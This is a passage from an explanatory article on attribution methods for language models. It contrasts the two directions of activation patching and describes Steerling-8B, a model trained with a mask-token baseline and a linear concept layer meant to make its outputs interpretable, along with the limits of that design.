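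It can help to patch in the other direction, running the model on the replacement input and restoring one component to its original activation. This tests sufficiency instead of necessity. Kramár and colleagues mention that both directions are common. Edin and colleagues acknowledge that whether to patch components separately or together depends on the causal question. GIM is always based on the assumption that interacting attention scores change together, which they call naive.

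### Training models to support attribution

All these methods explain models that weren't trained to be explainable. In *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) argue that this is the underlying problem, because ordinary training does nothing to ensure that a network responds sensibly when someone removes a feature, or to tie any internal direction to a meaning. Their company, Guide Labs, built these requirements into the training of Steerling-8B, a language model with 8 billion parameters.

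The first change is to the baseline. Steerling-8B is trained to fill in randomly chosen words that have been replaced with a special mask token, so it learns to treat the mask as missing information. Masking a word to measure its importance therefore gives the model a familiar kind of input, whereas a black image or a zero vector may be unlike anything in an ordinary model's training data.

This is a good answer to the objection that removal creates impossible inputs, but it commits the user to one meaning of removal. A model that fills in masked text well gives its best prediction from the visible words, which is close to conditional removal. A visible word can therefore get credit for helping the model predict a hidden one, even if the model would ignore the visible word when given the full text.

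The second change is a layer of concepts just before the output. Madsen and colleagues used an automatic system to label more than a trillion tokens of text with over 33,000 concepts, then trained the model to represent those concepts. The logit for each token is the sum of the concepts' contributions and a part for whatever the named concepts don't cover. The model is linear from this layer to the logits, so there are no interactions to divide, and a concept's contribution is as clear as weight times value in a linear regression. But the layers below are an ordinary network, so attributing a concept to the words that activated it raises all the usual questions.

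Madsen and colleagues report that the concept layer makes up 4% of the model's parameters. On standard benchmarks, Steerling-8B came within about 10% of the average for comparable open models, which were trained with 2 to 16 times as much computing power. That comparison mixes the effect of making the model interpretable with the effect of less training. Better evidence comes from smaller models they trained with and without the concept layer, over a thousandfold range of computing power. The layer made performance slightly worse, but the gap didn't grow with scale, and the models' concepts matched their human labels more closely as the models got larger.

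The developer measured its own design, and most of the measurements concern the concepts, not the scores for input words. If two words in a prompt affect the output only in combination, a trained mask reliably shows what happens when either or both are missing, but it doesn't determine how to divide their joint effect between them.
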